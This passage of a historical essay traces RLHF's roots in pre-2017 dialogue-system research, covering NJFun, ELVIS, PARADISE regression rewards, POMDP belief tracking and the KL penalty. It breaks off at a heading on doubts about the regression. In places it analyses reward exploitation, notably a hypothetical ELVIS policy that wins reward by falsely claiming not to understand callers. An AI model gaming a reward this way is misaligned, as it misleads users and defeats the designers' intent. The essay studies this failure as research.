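# Learning from users' judgements before 2017: dialogue systems, affective computing and the origins of preference-based fine-tuning

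## The later method and the research that came before it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers collect the judgements, fit a function that predicts them, and adjust the system until its behaviour scores well on that function. The method became widely known at the end of 2022 through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of "post-training", the stages of tuning that follow a language model's first training on text.

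Most parts of preference-based fine-tuning existed before the method had a name. Researchers building telephone dialogue systems, emotion-sensing computers, teachable robots and music generators worked out many of them between 1997 and 2016, usually for quite different purposes. They also ran into several of the problems that developers of language models met later.

### How RLHF tunes a language model

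Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that, given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany. Developers therefore usually begin the next stage by training it on example questions with good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

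Suppose someone asks the model how to sleep better, an example that Lambert also uses. The model could answer with one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a dark, quiet room. It could also write a page of headed lists, with steps for tonight, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. Both answers are correct, and it would be hard to write a formula that picks the better one, but a person can read both and choose. RLHF uses such choices to train the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people pick the best of four outputs, because people in early trials struggled to give consistent numerical scores. Ouyang and colleagues asked hired labellers to rank between four and nine outputs.

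People are far too slow to judge every answer a model produces in training. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, but had only 5,000 human choices for their simplest tasks. A reward model can score the answers that nobody has read. It is a second network, usually adapted from the language model itself, that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Training raises the scores of the answers people chose relative to the ones they rejected. The wider the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring answer. If most people preferred the long answer about sleep, the reward model will score it above the short one.

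In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself, this process goes wrong. The reward model is trustworthy only for text resembling the text that people judged, and the algorithm will happily leave that region if the scores are higher outside it. So developers charge the model for moving away from its starting point, which is called the prior policy here and the reference model in later papers. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the plain score $r(x,y)$ of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with

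$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ gives the tuned model's probability for the answer, $\rho$ gives the prior policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price. Averaged over the tuned model's answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another; hence the name KL penalty.

Suppose the long answer scores 2, the short one scores 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If tuning makes the long answer ten times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.46 and the answer's net score is 1.54. If it becomes a thousand times as likely, the penalty is 1.38 and its net score is 0.62, lower than that of a short answer whose probability hasn't changed. The penalty therefore weakens the preference for long answers before they displace all others.

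The penalty offers little protection when the judgements themselves are faulty. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. People liked the results, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. This would be reward exploitation, which means scoring highly on the reward in a way its designers did not want. Still, the method achieves a lot with modest data. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even though the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

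### Policy, reward, return and the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, and the earlier researchers used the same words. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action; $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $r$ is the number that training tries to make as large as possible over an interaction. Rewards can arrive at every step, so the quantity that matters is their sum over the whole interaction, the return:

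$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many researchers multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that an earlier reward counts for more than the same reward later. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used one in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* to model calls to NJFun, a system they built to tell telephone callers about things to do in New Jersey. In their sample call, someone asks for winetasting in Lambertville in the morning, and the speech recogniser garbles part of the request. The system's possible actions are then to check that it heard the town correctly or to move on without checking. The state is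 a short summary of the call so far, with items such as the recogniser's confidence in what it heard. The transition probabilities describe how callers tend to react, and Singh and colleagues estimated them by counting how often each next state followed a given action in a given state. In their experiments, the reward came only at the end of the call.

The Markov assumption requires that summary to contain everything about the call so far that the policy needs. A complete recording would leave nothing out, but hardly any two calls would share a state, so there would be nothing to count. A brief summary makes counting possible but may omit something the policy needs. Singh and colleagues left this design choice to a skilled human.

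Standard RLHF for language models is a much simpler problem than the one dialogue systems posed. The question is the state, the entire answer is the action, and the episode ends with a single reward, which is also the return. Designers of dialogue systems had to work out which of a dozen turns deserved credit for a call that ended well (the problem of temporal credit assignment). Treating a whole answer as one action avoids much of this difficulty, but training then takes no account of where the conversation is heading.

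### Four research communities

Research on spoken dialogue came closest to the chatbot in its aims. Walker (2000), at AT&T Labs in New Jersey, described a system called ELVIS in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*. ELVIS read people their email over the telephone and had to decide, for instance, how much detail to put in a summary of an inbox. Experts designed the component that makes such choices, the dialogue manager, by hand, and Walker regarded the work as still more art than science. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treated the design task as an optimisation problem and mapped it to a Markov decision process (MDP). The hope was to learn from calls what designers had been guessing. A group at the University of Cambridge continued this work into the 2010s with a telephone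 guide to about 150 local restaurants and other venues. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) presented a late version of the system, which learned its policy and its reward model together from callers' verdicts on whether a call had succeeded.

Rosalind Picard's group at the MIT Media Lab wanted computers to notice how their users felt. Picard's technical report *Affective Computing*, which gave the field its name, defined it as computing that relates to, arises from or influences emotion, and also discussed computers that might "have emotions" of their own. Picard (2010) recalled that the work was prompted by a newspaper article about an inventor who measured emotion from the way people pressed a button that did not move. *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* described her group's systems,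 which detected states such as frustration, confusion and interest, partly from what users reported and partly from how they expressed themselves at the time. The connection to learning is clearest in *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999), where expressions of frustration or dislike help to indicate when and how a machine should adapt. Such expressions are evidence about a person, and somebody has to assign them numerical values before they can serve as a reward.

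Researchers working on robots and software agents wanted people to be able to train a machine by watching it and reacting, without programming it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace learning directly from human rewards back to Isbell and colleagues in 2001 and to TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In TAMER, a person scores an agent's actions as it performs them, and the agent fits a model to the scores. Other researchers had the trainer recommend actions or criticise them. Histories of RLHF tend to start around the time of this work. Lambert's opens with TAMER and includes no spoken dialogue system from before 2017.

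The fourth community built neural networks that produce sequences, such as translated sentences or melodies. These networks were usually trained to predict the next item, which gave output that was plausible from one step to the next but lacked structure over longer stretches. Music networks got stuck repeating a note, or wandered. By 2015 some researchers were continuing the training with reinforcement learning. In translation, the reward was BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human one. These rewards came from formulas, with no person in the training loop. The community contributed the practice of starting from a network already trained to predict sequences and correcting it with further training.

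### Inherited, found again or dropped

The end of 2016 is a sensible cutoff because of two papers published seven months apart. In November 2016, Jaques, Gu and colleagues, in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, took a network trained on 30,000 songs and tuned it with a reward for obeying rules of melody, such as staying in key. To stop it from settling on a dull tune that satisfied every rule, they also rewarded notes that the original network found probable, and in two variants they penalised KL divergence from that network. This is the last step of the RLHF pipeline, except that the reward came from rules instead of human judgements. People rated the finished melodies, but their ratings were not used in training.

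In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues supplied the other half of the method, learning from human choices, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a policy trained on its scores. There was no pretrained model for the policy to stay close to. Christiano and colleagues said that the basic approach already existed and described their main contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues combined learning from human choices with a KL constraint, crediting Christiano for the first and Jaques for the second. Work published before 2017 cannot have borrowed from the Christiano paper, but later work that resembles it may have.

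An idea is *inherited* when a documented link connects the later work to the earlier one. The KL constraint is a clear example. An idea is *found again* when it reappears without such a link, and *dropped* when later work does not take it up. Ideas from a single paper can fall into different categories. Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty from the music paper but dropped its rules of melody. What a later method drops can matter a good deal. Callers to the Cambridge system judged their own calls and knew what they had wanted, whereas the labellers for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller might misread what the user had meant.

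Su and colleagues in 2016 and Christiano and colleagues in 2017 both trained a reward model while the policy was still learning, and both used the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to ask people about. Even so, the later method may not have come from the earlier one. The Christiano paper's review of related work does not mention Su, and both papers cite a 2014 study of robot learning by Daniel and colleagues for choosing queries in this way. That common source explains this part of the similarity at least as well as borrowing would. The problem itself also helps explain the similarity, since anyone who needs thousands of judgements but can collect only a few hundred will think of predicting the rest. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, independent discovery has happened in this field before, when two groups separately introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011.

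A citation proves that the authors knew of a work, but not that they got the idea from it. Ideas also spread through conversations and job changes that leave no citation. The conclusion that an idea was "found again" therefore rests only on the available documents, and a new document could overturn it.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that RLHF took its optimisation methods from control engineering, where success is clearly defined, and that assumptions that were harmless there can become blind spots when the target is human preference. If they are right, tracing where a part of the method came from is useful beyond assigning scholarly credit, because it is a good guide to which assumptions came with that part.

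## Conversation as a series of rewarded decisions

The dialogue manager of a conventional telephone system is a flow chart that a designer draws by hand, with boxes for states and actions and arrows for what a caller might say. Speech recognition errors make this difficult, because the designer has to decide at every point what should happen if the system has misrecognised the caller's last words. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put the word error rate in cars and public spaces at 15% to 30%, even after decades of progress. To test their decisions, designers built several versions of a system, recruited callers for each and compared the statistics. This was expensive, and Singh and colleagues noted that an experiment usually covered only a handful of policies.

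### Dialogue design as an optimisation problem

In 1997 Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed treating the conversation as a Markov decision process and letting reinforcement learning find the policy. Young and colleagues credit them with the idea. The fuller account that they published with Wieland Eckert in 2000, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, describes any dialogue system by its states, the actions open to it and its strategy, which is their word for a policy. The designer then writes down an objective covering whatever matters in the application. An objective that combines length, errors and user satisfaction could look like this:

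$$C = w_L\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] + w_E\,\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}] - w_S\,\mathbb{E}[\text{satisfaction}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many calls, and the weights $w$ set how much each item counts. The best policy has the lowest $C$, or equivalently the highest reward $-C$.

Suppose a travel system needs a day and a month. It can ask for them separately, which takes two turns, or together, which takes one turn but makes the answer harder to recognise. Let the chance of getting each item wrong be $p_1$ when the system asks separately and $p_2$ when it asks for both at once. Leaving satisfaction aside, separate questions cost $2w_L + 2p_1w_E$ and the combined question costs $w_L + 2p_2w_E$. Separate questions are better when

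$$2(p_2 - p_1)\,w_E > w_L$$

With error rates of 5% and 15%, that holds if one error is worse than five extra turns. The error rates come from data, but somebody still has to decide how bad an error is. The formulation moved the designer's judgement out of the flow chart and into the weights, where there was at least much less of it to exercise. (Other researchers soon tried to fit the weights to callers' ratings.)

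Learning from an objective also differs from imitating recorded dialogues. An imitating system learns to do what the operator in the recording did in the same situation, much as language models now learn from example answers before they are trained with rewards. The recording doesn't show whether another action would have worked better. Human operators also make far fewer recognition errors than speech recognisers do, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from such errors, which a machine needs to learn. Recordings of an existing automatic system mostly contain that system's own choices, and Young and colleagues warned that it can be hard to find a collection varied enough to train a significantly different policy.

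A system has to experiment to do better than the examples it learns from. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert let theirs practise on a simulated user, and Singh and colleagues mention that it was free to open a conversation by saying goodbye. But a system that learned from real callers could only try actions that would make sense to them.

### NJFun's states and choices

NJFun, a guide to New Jersey built by Singh and colleagues, asked callers for the kind of activity, the place and the time of day. It asked for each at most twice, then searched its database, treating any missing answer as a match for every entry. Singh and colleagues set the obvious decisions by hand and had the system learn two other kinds.

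One decision was how much freedom to give the caller. "How may I help you?" lets people say everything at once, but the recogniser must then handle almost any reply. "Please say the name of the town or city that you are interested in" invites a short answer, and the system can restrict the recogniser to place names. NJFun could also ask the narrow question while listening for a broad answer. The other decision was whether to check a fact that the recogniser had returned. Designers disagreed about both decisions, and some users liked frequent checks even when unnecessary.

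In one published call, a caller asked for a historic site to visit in Stanhope that morning, and the recogniser returned something about a zoo. NJFun asked whether the caller wanted a zoo, the caller rejected this, and NJFun got the activity right on the second attempt. It then tried to get the place by saying "Please give me more information", but the caller said nothing. When it asked for the place again, the recogniser returned only "What historic". NJFun moved on and asked for the time of day, but the caller was still answering the previous question and said "Stanhope". The recogniser could accept only times of day at that point, so it returned nothing. NJFun found 11 historic sites across New Jersey and offered the first three. The caller rated the call "bad".

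For learning, NJFun reduced each moment of a call to seven features:

- whether it had greeted the caller;
- which of the three facts it was working on;
- the recogniser's confidence (low, medium or high), or the caller's yes or no if NJFun had checked;
- whether it had a value for the fact;
- how many times it had asked;
- whether the recogniser had last listened for a narrow or a broad answer;
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call.

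Only 62 combinations of feature values could occur. The features did not include the name of the town, which the program stored separately for the database search, so whatever NJFun learned from a call about Stanhope applied equally to Lambertville. Singh and colleagues allowed a choice of two actions in 42 of the 62 states, which gives $2^{42}$ possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.

### From 311 calls to a policy

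The training callers were 54 AT&T employees from outside the project. Each had six assigned tasks, such as finding a museum near Morristown for a rainy afternoon, and together they completed 311 calls. At each of the 42 choice states, NJFun chose between the two actions at random. The hand-made restrictions mattered because of this randomness. Singh and colleagues had written the prompts so that any sequence of them would sound sensible and could still finish the task. The data were well balanced. NJFun opened 155 calls with the narrow greeting and 156 with the open one, and only eight states, all near the end of a call, had fewer than ten visits.

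The reward was $+1$ if NJFun searched the database with exactly the three facts in the task description and $-1$ otherwise. From the logs, Singh and colleagues estimated the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, by the counting that the previous section described. They then computed the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, meaning the average return if NJFun takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

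$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the average immediate reward, which was zero until the end of the call, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was set to 1. The equation defines each value in terms of the values that come after it. Value iteration solves it by starting from rough guesses and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

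Near the end of a call, NJFun may be in a state where it has a time of day but little confidence in it. If 60% of calls from that state succeed when NJFun continues without confirming the time, that action is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If 80% succeed when it asks the caller to confirm, asking is worth 0.6. The policy is therefore to ask, and the state is worth 0.6, which is the value used to evaluate the decisions leading up to it. Repeating this calculation back to the start of the call gives early decisions credit for a reward that arrives only at the end.

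Each call provides evidence about every choice state it passes through, and the computation combines evidence from different calls, so no one has to try all 4.4 trillion policies. Comparing whole policies, as designers had done before, discards most of this information.

The learned policy began with the open greeting and asked narrower questions if that failed. When it had to ask again for the activity, it also restricted the answers the recogniser would accept, but when it asked again for the place, it generally still allowed a broad answer. It mostly asked callers to confirm facts when confidence was low, but the threshold depended on the fact, on whether the recogniser had been restricted and on how the call had gone so far. Singh and colleagues said they would not have predicted the pattern of fallback questions.

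### What improved and what did not

Another 21 employees then made 124 complete calls to a version of NJFun that used the learned policy. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%. The table gives the average of every measure that Singh and colleagues compared. "Partial completion" is the number of correct facts, or $-1$ if any fact is wrong. "Recognition" gives one point for each correct fact and half a point for each blank.

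| Measure (range) | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (−1 to 1), the reward | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Partial completion (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Recognition (0 to 3) | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Web feedback: good, so-so, bad (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
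| NJFun understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policy had no effect. The only measure that NJFun optimised had a p-value of 0.059, narrowly missing the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, while two related measures met it. Singh and colleagues reported the 0.059, but their discussion section still calls the improvement in the reward significant. The policy seems to have produced a real but modest improvement.

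The gain was also uneven. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues suggested that the policy suited people who had already had some practice. The subjects of the tasks could also explain the difference, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. When the system chose at random, callers did worse on the later tasks, which practice alone would not produce.

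According to the estimated MDP, the learned policy should have earned an average of 0.534, which corresponds to completing about 77% of calls, but the policy earned 0.274. Some shortfall is to be expected, because value iteration picks whichever action looks better in the training calls, and some actions look better by luck. The same bias affects the comparison with five standard hand-designed policies. Singh and colleagues evaluated each policy on the training calls in which the random choices happened to match it. The learned policy averaged 0.67 on its 12 matching calls, against 0.27 for the best of the five, which always used open questions and always checked. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), even though these calls had helped to select the learned policy.

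The estimated MDP overestimated the reward of the policy chosen using it, but it was still reasonably informative about policies in general. Across 1,000 randomly chosen policies, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.31 with the average reward on matching calls. For the policies with the most matching calls, the correlation was 0.5.

### Ratings collected but not optimised

At the end of each call, NJFun asked callers to rate it as "good", "so-so" or "bad", and they gave the rating again in a web survey that included other questions. These ratings could have been the reward, but Singh and colleagues used task completion instead. They said the set-up could provide either measure and gave no reason for choosing completion.

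Completion has fairly clear practical advantages, though. The callers had assigned tasks, so a program could label each call by comparing its log with the task description, without asking anyone. The label also meant the same thing for every caller. Ratings are less dependable. Young and colleagues later complained that even a plain question about success gets unreliable answers, since many users say yes to be polite and others say no because they expected the impossible. But the log is enough only when somebody knows in advance what the caller wants, and a public service or a chatbot has no task description to check it against.

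The evidence in the table is too thin to show that users were indifferent to NJFun's improvement. There were only 21 test callers, they were not the people who had rated the training system, and the changes in the five ratings were small and went in both directions. A modest rise or fall in satisfaction could have gone undetected. The experiment does show that a measurable gain in completion need not bring a visible gain in ratings, so a designer who wants satisfied users cannot assume that raising completion will satisfy them.

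On all five questions, though, fewer callers gave extreme answers in either direction. Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation. One guess is that random choices had produced some lucky calls and some very bad ones, while a fixed policy treated callers more evenly. The researchers left this question to future work, along with the possibility of learning the reward function itself.

### When the system cannot be sure what the caller wants

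Young wrote in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that a robust dialogue system needs an objective measure of success and an explicit way of handling uncertainty. NJFun had a measure of success but handled uncertainty crudely, keeping only the recogniser's best guess and a confidence grade of low, medium or high. Williams (2010) pointed out in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that recognition errors are impossible to detect reliably, so a system can never know for certain what state the conversation is in. A confidence grade helps, but a wrong guess can receive the same high grade as a correct one.

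A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes this into account. The true state, which includes what the user wants, stays hidden, and the system keeps a probability for each possibility. Young and colleagues believe that Nicholas Roy and colleagues were the first to use the idea in spoken dialogue, in 2000, and Williams and Young developed it in an article of 2007. The set of probabilities is the belief state, $b$. After the system takes action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ from the recogniser, it updates the belief:

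$$b'(s') = \eta\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state $s'$ before the new evidence, allowing for the chance that the user has changed their mind. The factor $P(o \mid s',a)$ measures how well the evidence fits that state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a caller wants Lambertville, and the system at first considers Lambertville, Morristown and Princeton equally likely. The caller's first answer is noisy and fits Morristown best, with a likelihood of 0.5, against 0.4 for Lambertville and 0.1 for Princeton. The system asks again, and the second answer fits Princeton best, with a likelihood of 0.5, against 0.4 for Lambertville and 0.1 for Morristown. A system that keeps only the best guess each time has two conflicting answers, both wrong. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.16 for Lambertville and 0.05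 for each of the others, so Lambertville has a probability of about 62%, although it was not the best match for either answer.

The policy then chooses its action based on the whole belief state. It will probably check with the caller if the leading candidate has a probability of 62%, but can move on if the probability is 98%. If the caller objects, the leading candidate's probability falls and another candidate takes its place, so the designer doesn't have to write a special routine for correcting mistakes.

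All this takes a lot of computation. Young and colleagues noted that even a moderately sized system can have more than $10^{10}$ states, with as many actions and observations. Researchers made the problem manageable by splitting the state into the user's goal, the latest utterance and the history of the dialogue. They also tracked only the most likely goals or treated items such as food and area separately, and the policy used a short summary of the belief state. Even then, one typical system needed around 100,000 training dialogues, far more than real callers could provide, so most training dialogues were with simulated users.

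Blaise Thomson and Steve Young compared three dialogue managers for a tourist information service, using 5,000 simulated dialogues at each speech recognition error rate. The reward was 20 for success, minus the number of turns. With few errors, all three did equally well. As errors increased, a manager that tracked beliefs but followed a hand-written policy outperformed a conventional one, and a manager that tracked beliefs and learned its policy did better still. The comparison therefore separates the contribution of belief tracking from that of reinforcement learning.

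A public test in 2010 gave similar results. Several research groups ran their systems on a live bus information line in Pittsburgh, which people called from mobile phones, often in noisy places. Young and colleagues report that the two POMDP systems performed better than the hand-coded one when speech recognition was poor. When recognition was good, the hand-coded system, which had been refined for years, performed slightly better. The POMDP gave dialogue systems a much better estimate of what the user had said, but most designers continued to reward success and penalise length.

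### A menu of prepared moves

These systems chose among predefined moves rather than composing text. NJFun chose between two moves at a time, and Singh and colleagues had written the wording of both. The later systems had more moves to choose from. Young and colleagues describe policies that choose among roughly ten to thirty summary actions, such as "confirm the type of food". A hand-written rule then fills in the most likely value, for example Chinese, and a separate component turns the result into a sentence.

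The menu made random exploration tolerable for callers and shortened training. It also let companies impose rules, such as requiring a bank's system to obtain a password before transferring money. But Young and colleagues acknowledged that a designer might leave the best action off the menu by mistake, and the system could then never learn to choose it.

A short menu also limited the damage that a badly chosen reward could do. The worst NJFun policy would have asked needless questions or skipped useful ones, but a person would still have written every sentence it used. A language model has no such menu, which is why its developers need something like the KL penalty. NJFun could try each of its greetings about 150 times and compare the results, but a model that writes whole answers may never produce the same one twice, so its developers cannot estimate values by counting.

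The limited menu of actions may partly explain the flat ratings. The caller who wanted Stanhope and said "bad" might have been annoyed by the wording of the questions, the synthetic voice or the offer of 11 sites from all over the state. NJFun could learn which prepared wording to use for a question and when to check an answer, but none of its 4.4 trillion policies could produce a new wording or change how it presented its results.

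## Fitting a reward to users' ratings

NJFun's designers set its reward by hand, as a score for task completion. Such a reward is easy to compute but does not take callers' judgements into account. Raw ratings, which NJFun collected but did not train on, come from the callers themselves, but they exist only for rated calls, and careless ratings count as much as considered ones. A learned reward is a function that researchers fit to the ratings of some calls to predict, from the log of another call, how a user would have rated it. The reward model in RLHF is a learned reward. Dialogue researchers had one by the late 1990s, a linear regression originally designed to compare systems.

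### Satisfaction as a weighted sum

In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone systems for Italian train times. One system asked callers to confirm each city before it went on. The other slipped its guess into the next question, as in "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?", and left the caller to object. The careful system completed more calls but took about twice as long, and the comparison gave no way to decide which mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to let users' satisfaction decide. Their method collects satisfaction ratings in a survey, measures how far each call succeeded and what it cost, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings:

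$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success, and each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of corrections. The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which puts times and counts on the same scale so that their weights can be compared.

The success measure makes an allowance for luck, because a system that has only two departure periods to choose from will get half of them right by guessing:

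$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of facts that were correct, and $P(E)$ is the share expected to be correct by chance. In an invented example from Walker and colleagues, the careful system gets 79.5% of facts right and the quicker one 59%, with 7.9% expected by chance. The values of $\kappa$ are then 0.777 and 0.555.

They also demonstrated the regression on invented results for 16 callers, which are not evidence of what callers like. It gave a weight of 0.40 to success and $-0.78$ to the number of utterances spent on repairs. The total number of utterances dropped out because its correlation with repairs was 0.91 and it added almost nothing. With these weights, the system that got fewer facts right scored higher because its calls needed far fewer repairs.

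Walker and colleagues pointed out that once the weights are known, nobody needs to collect more ratings. This makes the formula usable as a reward. They also advised caution about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and noted that satisfaction might not be a simple sum of success and costs. Both warnings matter more in training than in evaluation, because each change of policy makes the system slightly different from the one whose calls were used to fit the weights.

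### ELVIS and its four measures

Walker used PARADISE to give ELVIS, the telephone email reader, its reward. ELVIS had three kinds of choice to learn. It could lead the conversation by telling callers what to say, or wait for them to take the initiative. It could summarise a folder by sender, by subject or by both, and it had three ways of responding when several messages matched a request. In the training calls ELVIS chose at random. Seventy-three people made three calls each, 219 in all, and after each call they answered nine questions about such things as the pace, the voice and whether ELVIS had understood them. Their answers added up to a satisfaction score that Walker gives as running from 8 to 40. The regression produced this formula:

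$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}$$

- Comp is 1 if the caller believed they had completed the task and 0 if not.
- MRS, the mean recognition score, measures how much of the caller's speech ELVIS understood. People compared the recordings with the logs by hand, giving half marks if ELVIS caught one of two concepts, and Walker combined the result with the number of rejections.
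- BargeIn% is the number of times the caller interrupted ELVIS, divided by the number of utterances.
- Rejection% is the number of times ELVIS had too little confidence in what it had heard and told the caller so, again divided by the number of utterances.

Walker standardised all four, so a call one standard deviation above average in recognition scores 0.54 higher. Together, the four explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction. To check for overfitting, Walker repeatedly fitted the formula to 90% of the calls and tested it on the rest, where it explained 38% on average. The formula was therefore stable, though it explained a modest share of the variance. But the held-out calls came from the same random policy as the others, so the check did not test how well the formula would predict satisfaction under a policy optimised for its score.

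Walker used this score as the reward at the end of each call and computed the values of earlier choices by value iteration, as in NJFun. Task completion would have been a less useful reward, because people could finish their tasks under any of ELVIS's strategies and so all the strategies would have scored equally well. With the fitted reward, ELVIS learned to lead the conversation and to start reading the first matching message without being asked. It also learned to give a full summary at the start and shorter ones later, although Walker simplified this to short summaries throughout for the test.

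Six new people made 18 calls to the resulting system. Their satisfaction averaged 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047). The evidence is weaker than the p-value implies, because the 18 calls came from only six people and so are not independent. The training calls in which ELVIS led the conversation already averaged 28.9, so a designer who compared the two styles would have found a third of the improvement without reinforcement learning.

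The reward is also unlikely to explain the gain. The recognition score (0.82 in training and 0.81 in the test) and the rejection rate were practically unchanged. Interruptions, which the formula penalises, rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call. Only perceived completion improved, from 85% to 94%. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation for a yes-or-no measure, and multiplying by its weight of 0.27 gives 0.07. The formula therefore predicts almost no rise in satisfaction. Either the six callers liked something that the four measures did not cover, or they were easier to please than the first 73.

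### A bonus for not understanding

Walker reports a positive weight on rejections without comment. Read literally, it means that callers were more satisfied the more often ELVIS told them it hadn't understood.

A likely explanation is that the rejection rate overlaps with the recognition score. Suppose a rejected utterance counts as zero towards the recognition score, just as a misunderstood one does, and ELVIS understands eight out of ten utterances in each of two calls. It rejects the other two in one call and misunderstands them in the other. Both calls have a recognition score of 0.8, so the rejection rate only serves to separate the call with rejections from the call with misunderstandings. A positive weight would then mean that callers would rather repeat themselves than be misunderstood, which is quite believable because a misunderstanding can open the wrong message. ELVIS's averages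 fit this account. The calls in which callers had to take the initiative had twice the rejection rate of the others (8% against 4%) and lower satisfaction, so callers don't seem to have liked rejections in themselves.

The sign could also be an accident of the fitting. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), warn that when two predictors have a correlation above 0.7, small variations in the data can greatly change their weights. They did not test ELVIS. Larsen, in *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2003), quotes another formula for ELVIS from AT&T, which has weights of 0.21 on completion, 0.47 on recognition and $-0.15$ on elapsed time. It has no rejection term and explains 38% of the variance. If two such different formulas fit about equally well, the rejection weight deserves little trust. Overlap is still the better explanation of the sign, but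 neither the exact recognition formula nor the correlation is available to confirm it.

None of this makes the formula safe as a reward. Imagine a policy that can choose when to reject. Rejecting an utterance that it would have misunderstood leaves the recognition score alone and earns the bonus, which is fine. The trouble starts if it also rejects utterances that it has understood. Moving a share $\delta$ of the caller's utterances from "understood" to "rejected" changes the score by roughly

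$$\delta\left(\frac{0.15}{\sigma_R} - \frac{0.54}{\sigma_M}\right)$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the rejection rate and the recognition score. This is positive whenever recognition scores vary more than 3.6 times as much between calls as rejection rates do. The policy would then keep telling callers that it hadn't understood them, and since the formula has no term for length, nothing would stop it until people gave up on the task. If the recognition score leaves rejected utterances out altogether, exploitation is easier still, because rejecting anything difficult would raise both measures.

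Walker had fixed ELVIS's responses to low confidence in advance, so it could affect the rejection rate only indirectly, by choosing who led the conversation. The reward's bonus for rejections favoured letting callers lead, but the recognition score was so much worse when they did (0.72 against 0.88) that ELVIS learned to lead instead. Its limited choice of actions protected it from a flaw in its reward. The flaw is general, because a regression weight reflects what accompanied satisfaction in past calls, while reinforcement learning treats it as though more of the same thing would increase satisfaction.

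### Doubts about the regression

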